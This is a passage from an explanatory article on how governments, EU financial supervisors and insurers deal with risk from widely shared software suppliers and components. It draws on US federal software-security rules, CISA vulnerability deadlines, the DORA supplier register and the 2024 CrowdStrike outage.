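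The US government has used its purchasing and networks to encourage better security. But in January 2026, the White House budget office stopped requiring software suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices. Each federal agency can now decide what to ask of its suppliers.

There is some evidence that deadlines for users work. A 2021 directive gave civilian federal agencies a deadline for fixing each flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, and Bitsight found that they were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines. The agencies may differ in other ways, such as having larger security teams, so the directive may not explain the whole gap. CISA also lists a flaw only after it has evidence of attacks. The April database flaw was not on the list when Clark wrote about it on 27 April, the day after the first observed attack.

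### Banks and insurers

Financial supervisors have gone further than most in treating common suppliers as a shared risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and consider whether they depend too heavily on any one of them. Supervisors combine the registers to find suppliers that many firms use. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, and can now inspect them directly.

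The register gives supervisors a record of who shares a supplier, which the 500 clinics in the earlier example lacked. But it covers contracts, and a bank does not sign one to download LiteLLM or an open model. If a bank uses a product that contains either, the register may list the product's supplier but not the shared component. US banking regulators can examine companies that provide certain services to banks, but they also need to identify the supplier first.

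Insurers could reward good security by charging careful companies less. The failure of a shared component is harder to insure against, because it can produce thousands of claims at once. Fire insurance works because the many buildings an insurer covers rarely burn at the same time. If an insurer's customers all use the same software library, selling more policies increases its largest possible loss without making total yearly claims much more predictable.

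In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many owners still had to repair their computers by hand. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated that large US companies lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that loss.

Insurers limit how much they pay and exclude some widespread events. Since 2023, for example, the Lloyd's of London market has required its insurers to exclude the most severe state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. These limits help insurers survive a disaster but leave much of the loss with the component's users.
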